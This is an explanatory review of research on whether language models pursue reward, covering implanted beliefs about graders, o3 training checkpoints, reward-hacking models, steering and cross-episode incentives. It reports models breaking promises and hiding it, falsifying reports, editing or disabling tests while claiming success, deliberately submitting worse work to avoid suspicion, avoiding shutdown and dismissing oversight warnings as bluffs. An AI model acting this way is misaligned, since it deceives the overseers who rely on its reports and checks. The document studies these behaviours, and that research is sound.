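Stating a new belief in the prompt may not change what a model believes. The model may find a claim such as "OpenAI's leadership insists on for-loops" too odd to believe. A capable model may also recognise the stated conflict as a test and give whatever answer it thinks the testers want.

The researchers instead changed the model's beliefs through further training, using a method called synthetic document finetuning. They wrote a description of an imaginary world in which, for example, OpenAI's graders reward a certain style of code. A language model broke the description into separate facts and expanded them into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, academic papers and internal memos. The researchers then trained the model under study to predict the text of these documents, as in pretraining. In one document,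 the script of a screencast, solutions in the rewarded style pass 96% of code quality checks. The documents describe what graders reward but don't show AI systems adopting the style, because the model could then copy those systems' behavior.

The styles are three choices in writing Python code: building a list with a one-line "comprehension" or a for-loop, putting text in single or double quotes, and handling errors gracefully or letting the program fail immediately. In each case neither option is more correct, so a change in style can show whose preference the model is following.

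### Why the grader needs a rival

At first, the researchers gave models beliefs about only one party at a time. When they did this with models they had trained to please a known party, behaviour changed by about the same amount whichever party the documents described. One of these models had learned to please OpenAI's leadership. After training on documents about a fictional EU law that requires comprehensions, it reasoned that the leadership must want its code to comply, so it wrote comprehensions to please them. Similarly, a model that cares only about its users might learn that the grader rewards comprehensions, guess that users like them too, and write more of them.

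The final method blocks this guess by giving two copies of the model opposed beliefs. One copy learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and the other learns the reverse. The copy that believes users want comprehensions will write more of them if the model serves its users, and the other copy will write more if the model is a reward-seeker. Each copy trains on equal amounts of text about the two parties. Other pairs of copies replace users with OpenAI's leadership, which stands for the developer, or with the fictional EU law, which serves as a control because a coding model has little reason to care about it.

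Let $R_1$ be the share of rollouts with comprehensions in the copy that believes the grader prefers them, and $R_2$ the share in the copy that believes the rival does. The grader gap is

$$\Delta=\ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

Suppose the shares are 90% and 40%. The odds of a comprehension are then 9 in one copy and 0.67 in the other, so the gap in log odds is $2.20-(-0.41)$, or about 2.6. A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference.

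Using odds matters when a style is already common, because shares near 100% can't differ by much. Shares of 99% and 90% differ by only 9 percentage points, but the odds are eleven times as high in one copy as in the other, which gives a gap of 2.4. To keep the formula finite when a style appears in all rollouts or none, the researchers add one imaginary rollout with the style and one without it.

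### Checking the method on models with known aims

To test whether the gap shows whom a model is trying to please, the researchers trained one model to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, tasks where these parties wanted different things, and told it to please one of them. They kept the attempts that did so and had the model rewrite the reasoning so that pleasing that party appeared to be its own aim. They then trained each of the three models on the rewritten attempts for one party.

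On a set of 100 short Python tasks, all three models' gaps favoured the party each had learned to please. For example, when the grader and users disagreed about comprehensions, the two copies of the grader-pleasing model differed by 81 percentage points in how often they wrote comprehensions. The method also gave the right answer for the grader-pleasing and leadership-pleasing models on three other coding evaluations. But on those evaluations, the user-pleasing model appeared to side slightly with the grader against the user.

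Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the user-pleasing model rather than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, so training had to overcome that preference. The user-pleasing model also learned its role less thoroughly. When asked directly whom it was trying to please, it named users 82% of the time, while the grader-pleasing model named the grader 99% of the time. Its training still moved the gap towards the user on all four evaluations.

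This explanation is plausible, but it came after the result. If a model trained to please users can appear to side with the grader, a positive gap alone is weak evidence of reward-seeking. The documents about one party might also be more convincing than those about another, which would bias every gap in the same direction. Comparing two versions of one model with the same documents is more reliable, because most of that bias should cancel out.

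### What changed during o3's training

The main experiment makes that kind of comparison, using four checkpoints that OpenAI provided from a run that aimed to make o3 more capable. Checkpoints are versions of the model saved at different points in training. These had no safety training, so they are not the o3 that the public used. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering six pairings of the four parties, three coding styles and both directions of disagreement. They tested the copies on 14 coding evaluations, four of which they had used to check the method. The other ten place the model in a moral conflict, such as whether to sabotage a script that will shut it down, and also require it to write code. The researchers measured only the style of the code.

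Averaged over all 14 evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints when the grader was compared with users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law in turn. The gaps among those three changed much less, so the later checkpoints had not just become more responsive to documents about anyone's preferences. The table gives the estimated probability that the grader gap was larger at the latest checkpoint than at the earliest.

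| Evaluation | Grader against users | Grader against leadership | Grader against EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python tasks | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Broken promises | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Ethical dilemmas | 0.171 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| Agentic coding | 0.658 | 0.806 | 0.598 |
| Average of all 14 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The ethical dilemmas and the agentic coding tasks, which are multi-step programming exercises, give mixed results. In the ethical dilemmas, the gap probably shrank when the grader and users disagreed. The researchers don't know why, but they suggest that these tasks may prompt less reward-seeking or may remind the model of the documents less often. On the ten added evaluations, 20 of the 30 comparisons involving the grader gave a probability above 0.95.

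These probabilities account for chance in which rollouts the researchers sampled, but not for chance in the finetuning, since they trained each copy only once. To see how much finetuning results vary, they repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, with a different selection of documents each time. The share of comprehensions varied by only 4 percentage points at the end of training. However, any two selections shared more than 80% of their documents, so entirely new documents could produce more variation. Such variation seems unlikely to explain a rise that appears against all three rivals, but it could easily affect single comparisons.

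### Better memory or more interest in the grader?

In the ten added evaluations, the share of the longest reasoning traces that mentioned a preference from the documents also rose, from about 1% at the earliest checkpoint to 11% at the latest. A model that remembers the grader's preference more often would show a larger gap even if it cared no more about the grader than before.

To test this explanation, the researchers kept only rollouts in which the model's reasoning recalled a preference correctly. The probability that the average grader gap still grew was at least 0.997 against each rival. But this filter removed nearly all the data from the earliest checkpoint. It left at most 1.1% of that checkpoint's rollouts on each of the ten added evaluations, and none on several.

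A bigger problem is that when the checkpoints mentioned the documents in their reasoning, they almost always recalled the grader's preference and hardly ever a rival's. They had learned both, since they usually gave the right answer when asked directly. Højmark and colleagues found that the models they had trained to please a known party also remembered that party's preferences best, so this pattern may itself be a sign of reward-seeking. But it also weakens the contrast the method relies on, because a model that doesn't have the users' preference in mind could adopt the grader's style without noticing any conflict, and might even assume that users like it too.

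### Honesty that depends on the grader

The researchers also tested a choice that matters more than quotation marks, by writing documents about situations in which an AI system can finish its task only by secretly breaking a rule. In one version, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty, while the leadership wants the task finished.

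They then gave the model a coding task that requires a file-editing tool. To get permission to use the tool, the model must promise a supervisor never to use it. The model can finish the task only by breaking this promise.

The latest checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the earliest checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%. In log-odds, the gap between the two rates grew from about 0.7 to 4.2.

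In one rollout, the latest checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then considered whether the grader would accept an honest refusal, and concluded that the unit tests would fail. It made the promise, broke it by using the tool, and didn't tell the user. The researchers chose this transcript too, but it shows the model considering what both the leadership and the grader want, so the model can't have overlooked the conflict.

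After learning that the grader rewards finishing, the latest checkpoint broke its promises 87% of the time, close to its rate before the finetuning. Learning the opposite nearly stopped it from breaking them. The simplest explanation is that it already expected finished tasks to score well, as they usually do in training on coding.

At the earliest checkpoint, both beliefs reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made the model more honest whatever the grader wanted. That effect doesn't explain why the difference between the two beliefs was so much larger at the latest checkpoint.

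The pattern appeared again in a test where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. Changing the belief about the grader had a small effect on how often the earliest checkpoint falsified reports and a large effect on how often the latest did. Falsifying reports has little to do with editing code, so this result is encouraging evidence that the belief spreads. The promise task shows less about how far it spreads, because that task resembles the situations in the documents. The researchers ran the honesty experiments on only two of the four checkpoints.

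### A cheaper test gives a different answer

Højmark and colleagues also tried stating the conflicting preferences in the prompt, a method they had rejected. Both the earliest and latest checkpoints moved towards the grader's preferred style in every arrangement of the prompt, but the latest did not consistently move further. When the preferences appeared in the system prompt or in a separate message from the developer, the earliest checkpoint had larger gaps between grader and users and between grader and leadership. When they appeared in the user's message, the latest checkpoint had the larger gap between grader and users (69 percentage points against 56), and the gaps between grader and leadership were about the same. In five other tests that did not use the paired prompts, each checkpoint scored higher on two, and they tied on one.

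The researchers think it more likely that the prompts revealed to the model that it was being tested than that reward-seeking did not increase during o3's training. Reasoning about tests and oversight became more common during training, which may have distorted the later checkpoint's answers. The later checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general, so it may have responded less to anything in the prompt.

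Their argument is partly circular, because they distrust the prompt results in part for contradicting their expectation that reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking. But they also have separate evidence that such results are unstable. When they tested OpenAI's later model GPT-5.5 with the preferences in the user's message, it favoured the grader by 19 points against one rival and 40 against the other. After they added a short label suggesting that the task contained a subtle bug, it favoured the rivals instead, by 9 and 5 points. Because a label can reverse its results, the prompt method is a poor guide to how a model changed during training. Its disagreement with the document method is therefore only weak evidence against the document method, whose accuracy is still unproven.

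### Models trained to hack

If the method measures reward-seeking, it should give higher readings for models that learned to exploit their graders, unless the exploit is only a habit. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a habit, in which a model always marks difficult tests to be skipped.

Redwood Research supplied two reward-hacking models for the experiment. It had used reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks with unit tests, and both learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. Because Redwood trained the models independently, Højmark and colleagues could not have designed them to suit their method.

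On the short Python tasks, the researchers measured how often the models wrote comprehensions and averaged the differences between copies across the three alternatives to the grader. The average difference in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version trained to hack. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. This matches Redwood's informal impression that gpt-oss-120b had internalized the training more than Kimi had and reasoned more openly about reward. The average gap over the three styles also rose on most of the other evaluations, though for Kimi it was smaller or negative on the promise task, where the estimates were very uncertain.

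The documents never mention editing test files. A model that had learned only to edit test files would have no reason to change its quotation marks or loops because a document said graders liked them. The result for gpt-oss-120b is therefore good evidence that training on exploitable tasks taught the model to attend to graders in general. It doesn't show that the hacking caused this, which would require a comparison with a model that had the same amount of reinforcement learning on tests it couldn't edit.

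In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to imitate more than a thousand examples of harmless hacks on short tasks such as writing poems or simple functions. The models then hacked on new kinds of task. They also preferred less knowledgeable graders and, when asked to write their own reward functions, wrote ones that would give them maximum reward.

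If a model prefers a grader who is easy to fool, that suggests it is interested in the score itself, because having learned a single trick would not explain the preference. But GPT-4.1 also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to scoring, such as trying to avoid being shut down. It may have learned to play an untrustworthy character who games graders as part of a wider pattern of bad behaviour. And because these models learned by imitation, the result shows how hacking can spread once a model has picked it up, but not what reinforcement learning does by itself.

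### A single run and a delicate method

The evidence that reward-seeking grows during ordinary reinforcement learning comes from one training run of one model, o3. The closest evidence from another company is about grader awareness, which means that a model notices or thinks about its grader. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's findings that grader awareness increased as its models trained in environments where the grader was easy to exploit. A model can be aware of its grader without seeking reward, so these findings are consistent with the o3 result but don't replicate it.

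Most of the tasks were also short and simple. The researchers most want to know about long projects, such as AI systems doing AI research, but the method works worst on long tasks. According to *11 Open Empirical Problems in Reward-Seeking*, a follow-up post by the researchers, models seem to concentrate on a demanding task and never think about the implanted facts. Too little finetuning causes the same failure, while too much makes the model print text in the style of the documents during a test.

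The researchers needed many attempts to find a recipe that worked. If someone applied the method to a new model and found no gap, the model might not be a reward-seeker or the finetuning might have failed, and it would be hard to tell which. The repeated adjustments could in principle also have favoured the result the researchers expected, though the hackers from Redwood make this less of a worry.

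Finetuning can also change more than the intended belief. In a separate experiment, the researchers used documents to teach Kimi K2.5 that its developers would remove some of its abilities if it scored too well on a benchmark, to see whether it would deliberately do badly. It sometimes did, but for a different reason: it believed that the removal had already happened and that it was no longer clever enough to do well. The follow-up post proposes checking for such side effects by giving the original and finetuned models a large, varied set of prompts and seeing whether the new belief explains every difference between their answers. The researchers have not yet done this for the o3 checkpoints.

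The method also depends on models believing the documents. The researchers used language models to scan about 80,000 rollouts for signs of doubt, and read the most suspicious ones themselves. They found one in which a model considered that the information about grading might be a false lead. But a model could have doubts without writing them down, and more capable models may be better at noticing that the new facts conflict with what they already know. Højmark and colleagues have released their documents so that others can repeat the measurements, but in a discussion of the study, one of the researchers said they somewhat expected training on fake documents to stop working on more capable models.

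## Does following the grader show that reward is the goal?

Even if the synthetic documents changed what o3 believed, and the model sided with its grader more as training went on, Turner could still hold that reward is not the model's goal. A model could favor the code style its grader favors without having the grader's score as its goal.

### Gaming the task and wanting the number

By 2025, people kept asking Turner whether reward hacking by language models had refuted his essay. He replied that "reward hacking" has referred to two behaviours since 2016. In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended way to produce output that scores well, such as hard-coding the answers to unit tests. In reward optimisation, it tries to increase reward for its own sake, for example by overwriting the reward function so that it always returns the largest possible value. Turner thinks that almost all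 the hacking observed so far is specification gaming, while his essay was about reward optimisation. He admits that he nearly missed the distinction and had drafted a post conceding that part of the essay was wrong.

The distinction affects how to read results like those in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026). In four pairs of open models, reinforcement learning on reasoning raised the rate of specification gaming by 32% to 170%. Turner's account can explain this increase. If a shortcut scores well, the updates strengthen it, whether or not the model has any interest in reward.

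But reward optimisation, as Turner describes it, includes choosing ordinary actions because they maximise reward, as well as tampering. In 2025, he wrote that there was no experimental data on this, because different motives can produce the same behaviour. The later experiments that changed models' beliefs about their graders provide some data.

Turner's main evidence on tampering comes from *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), in which Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained versions of Claude on a series of exploitable tasks, beginning with ones that rewarded flattery. They then gave the models a chance to edit the code that computed their reward. Turner counts 8 edits in 33,000 trials. Anthropic's count was higher but under 50, so the rate was below 0.2% either way. A model whose overriding goal was reward would have edited the code almost every time.

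I think the low rate is less reassuring about what further training might do. The trials tested whether earlier exploits carried over to editing the reward code, and did not reward the edits. If training had rewarded them, it could have made even such a rare behaviour common, though perhaps only as a habit.

### What written reasoning leaves open

A model's written reasoning doesn't settle whether reward is its goal either. Talk of getting higher reward could be loose language or imitation, and even a sincere plan to get reward could serve some other goal. Turner's essay argued only against the remaining possibility, that the model wants reward for its own sake.

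OpenAI published reasoning from a late checkpoint of o3 that seems to fit this last possibility. The model had answered a private survey that would affect which upgrades it received. It then had to send a copy to a safety board, which would refuse the upgrades if the answers looked too power-seeking. The model wrote that "we only care about grade for this conversation", whereas an ambitious model might have thought about the upgrades. But it also used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably, as someone speaking loosely would. The researchers could not work out from its reasoning why it took misaligned actions.

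A model can also target the grader without reasoning about it in writing. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the two o3 checkpoints that Højmark and colleagues examined reasoned about graders in 30–32% of transcripts, but their final actions targeted the grader in 39–42%.

Imitation could also turn into real pursuit of reward. Turner now takes reward optimisation more seriously partly because models have been trained on text describing clever AI systems as chasing reward. A model that sees itself as a clever AI system may then start to chase it too. He also thinks a developer could easily make a language model prioritise reward by telling it to.

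### Choosing the hint over the instruction

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a much simpler test. The prompt asks the model for a number, and a tag hints that an odd number will earn reward, contrary to the instruction. The researchers call the share of odd answers the gaming rate. They compared an early and a late checkpoint from o3's capabilities training with OpenAI's released o3, which also went through safety training. The late checkpoint had the highest gaming rate however they worded the instructions.

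The model responded to the tag's meaning. It followed a tag named "reward" and, as training went on, increasingly followed tags named "score" or "grade", but it ignored tags named "cost" or "loss". The late checkpoint also followed a hint written in Brainfuck, a programming language made up of eight punctuation marks, after decoding it by reasoning alone.

In other variations, the model's behaviour doesn't look like skilful reward-seeking. The researchers added a notice that a certain percentage of responses would be checked for compliance with the user's instructions. The late checkpoint sometimes followed the hint even when the percentage made it almost certain to be caught. A model that believed the notice and cared about its score would presumably have obeyed the instructions. When the prompt said that a human would review its reasoning after any violation, the model often decided that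 this was a bluff. It also still sometimes followed the hint when told emphatically that the developers did not want it to.

The researchers say the test measures which interpretation of a strange prompt a model leans towards. The model often went through every plausible interpretation several times. A model trained on puzzles with hidden tests has some reason to suspect that a tag about reward is the real instruction. So the experiment shows that training made the model more likely to guess that it should follow the tag, but not what the model would do if it were sure what the user wanted.

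### What Turner's forecast requires

Turner predicts that reinforcement learning will not "spontaneously" produce a reward optimiser, and he has published criteria for deciding whether he was wrong. Someone would have to publish a result showing a system trained by reinforcement learning that meets three conditions:

1. It faces a clear choice between more reward without completing the task and completing the task without more reward. It chooses the reward more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks.
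2. This preference came from standard reinforcement learning, and not from instructions to maximise reward or finetuning on examples of doing so.
3. The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with the reward function, changing stored values or deceiving the process that assigns reward.

None of the evidence so far meets all three.

| Evidence | Chooses reward over the task in varied settings | Came from standard reinforcement learning | Acts on the signal itself |
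|---|---|---|---|
| o3 with implanted beliefs (Højmark and colleagues) | Not tested directly | Yes | No |
| o3 in *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* | In one setting | Yes | No |
| Redwood Research's hacking models | On the kind of task they trained on | Partly, since the tests were editable | Arguably |
| Claude in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* | No | No, the tasks encouraged exploits | Rarely |

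A model that writes list comprehensions because it thinks the grader rewards them still completes the task and doesn't tamper with the reward signal. The promise experiment comes a little closer to showing that reward is the goal. When the late o3 checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it usually kept its promise and left the task unfinished. It may have chosen reward over the task, but it may also have kept its promise in order to be honest.

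Redwood's models come closest to meeting the third condition, because a test file is part of the program that computes the reward. Editing that file could count as tampering or as just another trick for passing tests. The models would also have to prefer reward on tasks unlike those on which they learned to edit test files.

So the forecast has not been refuted, but its test is stricter than Turner's own definition of a reward optimiser, which requires only that a model reliably prefer reward to finishing the task. A model might abandon every task for a better score but leave the grading code alone because it expects to be caught if it tampers. That model would fit the definition but might not count as evidence against the forecast.

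A companion forecast resolves against Turner only if the first one does and there is also evidence that the model was not just copying a stereotype about AI. Researchers could provide that evidence by, for example, getting the same result with a model whose pretraining text never mentioned AI. A model that games its graders because it has read that AI systems do so is no safer for users than one that learned to in training, but the cause matters for choosing a remedy. Filtering the pretraining text might prevent imitation but would do less about a preference that training creates by itself.

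### Evidence from inside the network

Researchers can also look for motives in a model's internal activity. In a method called steering, they find a pattern of activity that corresponds to an idea, then add or subtract it while the model runs and see what changes.

In the experiment described earlier, Anthropic used steering to counteract Claude Fable 5's representation of the grader, which lowered the model's training reward. This is better evidence than a transcript would be that a model uses what it knows about its grader, though it may use that knowledge only to work out what counts as finishing the task. Højmark and colleagues add that Fable represented easy-to-hack tasks differently from hard-to-hack ones. Both this difference and the model's unwritten reasoning about graders grew during training.

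Another experiment, *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment*, used 270 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt said that grading was automated and the other said that a human would evaluate the answers. The researchers steered the model using the difference in its internal activity between the two kinds of prompt. Steering towards automated grading made its behaviour worse. In a follow-up, steering towards a human grader reduced misalignment in a test of harmful behaviour by AI agents. The steering vectors for the two kinds of grader pointed in similar directions, possibly because both contained the idea that someone is grading.

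If only the presence of a grader mattered, the kind of grader should make no difference. The results fit a model that adjusts to what each grader would accept. They also fit a model that has learned to associate automatic grading with exercises where taking shortcuts is normal, and human evaluation with situations where it should behave well. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by telling the model about an automatic grader that catches every shortcut and a human grader who catches none.

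### Pursuing reward only when work looks graded

The AI evaluation organisation METR has detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it has tested with the same agent software. According to Højmark and colleagues, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR also reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their evaluation's scorer worked.

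Yet a pseudonymous critic on LessWrong uses Sol for programming almost every day and has never noticed it cheat. The critic often asks it for advice on software design, where there is no answer key. A model that pursued reward in every situation would waste time looking for one and be nearly useless for this work. Any theory of these models' goals therefore has to explain their good behaviour too.

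The critic distinguishes reflexes from flexible pursuit of reward by how the behavior changes in response to new evidence. Claude Fable 5 has some irritating verbal habits, which probably pleased the language models that judged it in training. If a user explains that a habit annoys them, Fable can explain well why it doesn't work on that user but then repeats it, which suggests the habit is a reflex. A model that tries one exploit after another, learning from each failure, is pursuing reward flexibly.

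The critic hypothesizes that models pursue reward in this flexible way mostly when a prompt looks like a graded exercise, and that in ordinary work they do what the user means, much as people stop using exam technique when they get a job. The critic has noticed that Claude becomes fixated when given a numerical score, but produces much better solutions when given the same judge's criteria as a description of what the user wants. The critic admits that these observations are informal.

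The critic also objects that researchers are too quick to treat thoughts about grading as suspect. Some task writers want the model to think about how they will assess its work, because this helps it understand what counts as a good job. Others would find the same thoughts alarming. Both may write the same prompt, so the model has to guess what the writer wants, and researchers may then treat the guessing itself as a sign of trouble.

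One of the researchers who measured reward-seeking in o3 replied that many people see models hack during ordinary coding, and that in the experiments with implanted beliefs, models adapt to what they think the grader wants. The critic had already accepted that models adapt this way, and thought it consistent with behaviour that depends on context. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as specific to particular settings, so the two sides are closer than their heated exchange suggests.

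Other commenters offered different explanations for why the critic sees no cheating. One thought it depends on how long a model works unsupervised. They had told a model to keep working until a few hundred test cases passed, and came back hours later to a message reporting success. The model had disabled 15 of the tests as "impossible" and hard-coded the solutions to 10 others. Another commenter suggested that models cheat only when they are stuck, because they might get caught.

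The most damaging reply to the critic's argument is that reinforcement learning may also produce the good behaviour. Developers can use complicated graders and prompts that resemble real work. A model that can't guess what such a grader checks may do best by assuming that the grader rewards whatever the user wants. A model that faithfully helps its user with software design could therefore still be a reward-seeker, since helping would be its best guess at what scores well.

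### A means or an end?

A model that pursues reward may want it for its own sake (terminally) or as a means to another goal (instrumentally). Højmark and colleagues count both kinds of model as reward-seekers, so their measurements can't separate the two. Some people who read o3's reasoning concluded that it wanted only reward on the current episode, which they found relatively reassuring. In the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one of the researchers replied that "we can't tell what it is".

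The traditional way to tell a model that cares only about reward on the current episode from a schemer is an honesty test, which offers the model reward for revealing that it is misaligned. The first kind of model should take the offer. A schemer should decline, because its developers might respond by training its goals away. One commenter argued that the test with the odd numbers works the same way, because following such a crude hint exposes a flaw that developers know how to train against. A coherent schemer would therefore probably obey the instruction instead.

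The researcher disagreed for several reasons. The model often persuaded itself that nobody would catch it, or that the designers intended it to follow the hint, so it wasn't knowingly revealing misbehaviour. It had not had safety training, so it had little reason to expect misbehaviour to have bad consequences for it. It might also judge, correctly, that developers rarely do major retraining because of a small hack. And a model that first pursued reward to serve some lasting goal could have come to pursue it as a rule of thumb, without thinking about that goal any more.

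I think the commenter is right that crude hacking is evidence against a model being a careful schemer, but it is much weaker evidence against the model having long-term goals and poor judgement. The researcher doubts that this version of o3 was covertly pursuing a long-term goal, because it was not capable enough at long tasks, but expects the question to become more pressing as developers train models for longer tasks.

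More careful behaviour can be just as ambiguous. Højmark and colleagues describe a case in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct labels for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A schemer might do this to avoid attention, but a model that wanted only its score might also do it if it expected anyone who discovered the cheating to take the score away.

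### Experiments that could separate the motives

To tell these motives apart, researchers would have to change what the model believes about its score as well as what the grader prefers. The table shows how three simple kinds of model should behave if they believe each statement.

| What the model believes | Wants reward for its own sake | Wants reward as a means | Has misread the task |
|---|---|---|---|
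| The grader will compute a score, but it will have no further effect on anything | Still pursues the score | Ignores the score | Follows its reading of the task |
| The user wants only what the request describes, but the grader rewards something else | Follows the grader | Follows the grader if the score helps its other goal | Follows the user |
| It can enter any score it likes without doing the task | Enters a high score | Enters a high score if that helps its other goal | Does the task |

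The belief that the score has no further effect best distinguishes a terminal reward-seeker from an instrumental one. It would not identify a model that used to want reward as a means and now pursues it by rule of thumb, because that model would also keep pursuing reward. Some terminal reward-seekers might not enter a false score, because they want the grader's approval and consider a number they typed themselves worthless.

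Changing the model's belief about what the user wants would show whether it had only misread the task. Telling the model in the prompt what the user wants is unlikely to work on a model like the late o3 checkpoint, which dismissed a plain warning as a bluff. Researchers could try to implant the belief with synthetic documents, but they would need to check that the model recalled it during the task.

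Researchers could test these experiments on models built to have each motive. To make a model whose goal is reward, Turner suggests generating training examples with an instruction to maximise reward, then training the model on them with the instruction removed. If the experiments couldn't distinguish that model from one trained to pursue reward for the sake of another goal, they probably couldn't identify o3's motive either.

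## Can updates made within single episodes teach concern for later episodes?

A model that wants reward for its own sake could want it only in the current episode, or could want as much as possible in every episode to come. Developers have less to fear from the first kind, because it gains nothing from plans that bring reward only in later episodes. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action only with reward from its own episode, but this may not prevent a model from learning to care about later episodes.

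### A gain that cancels out

Suppose an action lowers the model's reward by 1 in the current episode and raises it by 3 in the next. For example, the model could spend part of a coding task writing a file that makes the next task easier. The policy gradient uses only the reward from the episode in which the model took the action, so it counts the action as a loss of 1 and makes it rarer. A process that chose between models by their total reward over both episodes would count the action as a gain of 2 and favour models that take it.

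The extra 3 reaches the training program as part of the next episode's reward, so one might expect it to strengthen the policy that earned it. Carlsmith says he is unsure about this in *Two concepts of an "episode"*, a section of his study of scheming. A small calculation settles it for the plain policy gradient. Suppose the model makes this investment half the time, and investing is the only thing that moves an episode's reward away from 0. The average reward is then 1. The push on the tendency to invest is the advantage times +0.5 when the model invests and times −0.5 when it doesn't.

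| Previous episode | Model invests now | Model doesn't invest now | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model invested | reward 2, push +0.5 | reward 3, push −1 | −0.25 |
| Model didn't invest | reward −1, push −1 | reward 0, push +0.5 | −0.25 |

The average push toward investing is −0.25, regardless of what happened in the previous episode. The inherited 3 strengthens whichever choice the model makes next, so its effect cancels out on average and only the loss of 1 from investing remains. Individual updates can still favor investing by chance.

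Refinements to the update rule don't necessarily extend credit across episodes. For example, *ECHO* (2026), a method for training tool-using agents, chooses which tokens get credit for a success based on a record of where the agent's working text came from. This changes how credit is divided within a rollout but doesn't take the next episode into account.

### Where an episode ends

The calculation applies to episodes as the update defines them, which may differ from the episodes a person would pick out. Carlsmith defines the incentivized episode as the stretch of time after an action over which training actively punishes the model for not optimising. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, this episode can be much shorter than six months but no longer, because no update can respond to anything that happens after 1 July. An intuitive episode is any natural-seeming unit that ends with a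 reward, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user.

What people call an episode often matches the span over which training makes a model look ahead, since designers tend to give the reward and reset the environment at the same point. But the two can differ. Current language models can reuse what they compute at one token when they process later ones, and training adjusts that computation to help with the later tokens too. So if someone calls the prediction of a single token an episode, they would be wrong to conclude that training never makes a language model look beyond the episode.

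Redwood Research's essay on fitness-seekers also points out that an episode need not match a transcript. If a model does a task and then gets a separate reward for honestly reporting whether it cheated, the report is its own episode. If several transcripts share one score, they form a single episode.

A grader can also reward an action today for its expected later effects. Carlsmith imagines a company that rewards a model for decisions that look good for long-term profit. If the company judges these decisions well, the highest-scoring model might really pursue long-term profit. He still calls long-term profit a beyond-episode goal, because the update responds to predicted rather than actual profit. One commenter thought his concept was confused and suggested that something he rules out by definition may only be rare. The company example gives the commenter some support, since it shows that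 short episodes can reward long-term goals if the grader looks ahead.

### Playing against one's past self

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether learners that are supposed to be short-sighted stay that way. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a learner causes in its own future inputs. The researchers call an incentive hidden if a learner wouldn't learn to act on it more often than chance, even with enough capacity and training.

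Their main test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. Here, the learner plays against its own previous move. These are its rewards:

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | +½ | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by ½ and raises the next one by 1. A learner that always cooperates averages a reward of 0, while one that always defects averages −½. The learner can't observe its previous move, and its policy is a single number that sets the probability of defecting.

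When REINFORCE updated each move using only that move's reward, the learners almost always learned to defect. Population-based training adds an outer loop that runs many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. With this loop added, large populations often came to cooperate, even though the rewards and the inner update rule stayed the same.

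This happens partly because the outer loop works over a longer period. It scores each learner by its reward on the last move of the interval, and a learner that usually cooperates tends to reach that move already benefiting from having just cooperated. To check this, the researchers tried an outer loop that instead used REINFORCE to raise the total reward over a set number of moves. Learners cooperated only when that number was greater than one.

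With population-based training, some cooperation appeared even when the interval was a single move, because the outer loop copies a learner's policy but not its history. Suppose five cooperating learners each score 0, and then one switches to defecting. It scores ½, so the program copies its policy over another learner's. On the next move, the new defector scores ½ because the policy it replaced had just cooperated, while the original defector scores −½. The program then copies one defector's policy over the other's, so defection doesn't spread to the cooperators.

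Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, sometimes learned to cooperate without any outer loop. When the researchers made it ignore future reward and explore at random a tenth of the time, it ended up cooperating most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. A learner that switches to defecting earns ½ for the first defection but −½ for each one after that, so its average for defecting falls until cooperating looks about as good. However, the researchers had to start the learner with an invented memory of a badly rewarded defection and with its previous move set to cooperation. Without this kind of start, it always learned to defect.

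None of these learners cared about the future, since one number can't represent a plan. The experiments show that a change to the training process can favour behaviour that leads to more reward later, even if the reward itself stays the same. The same change would presumably favour a more capable model that did care about later reward.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site whose recommendation system had to predict which articles readers would click. The recommendations also changed readers' interests and influenced which types of reader came back. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner than ordinary training did. It also led to larger changes in the readers, but only once accuracy passed 60%. At low accuracy, it led to smaller changes. Weak learners could therefore pass a test for this problem that stronger ones would fail.

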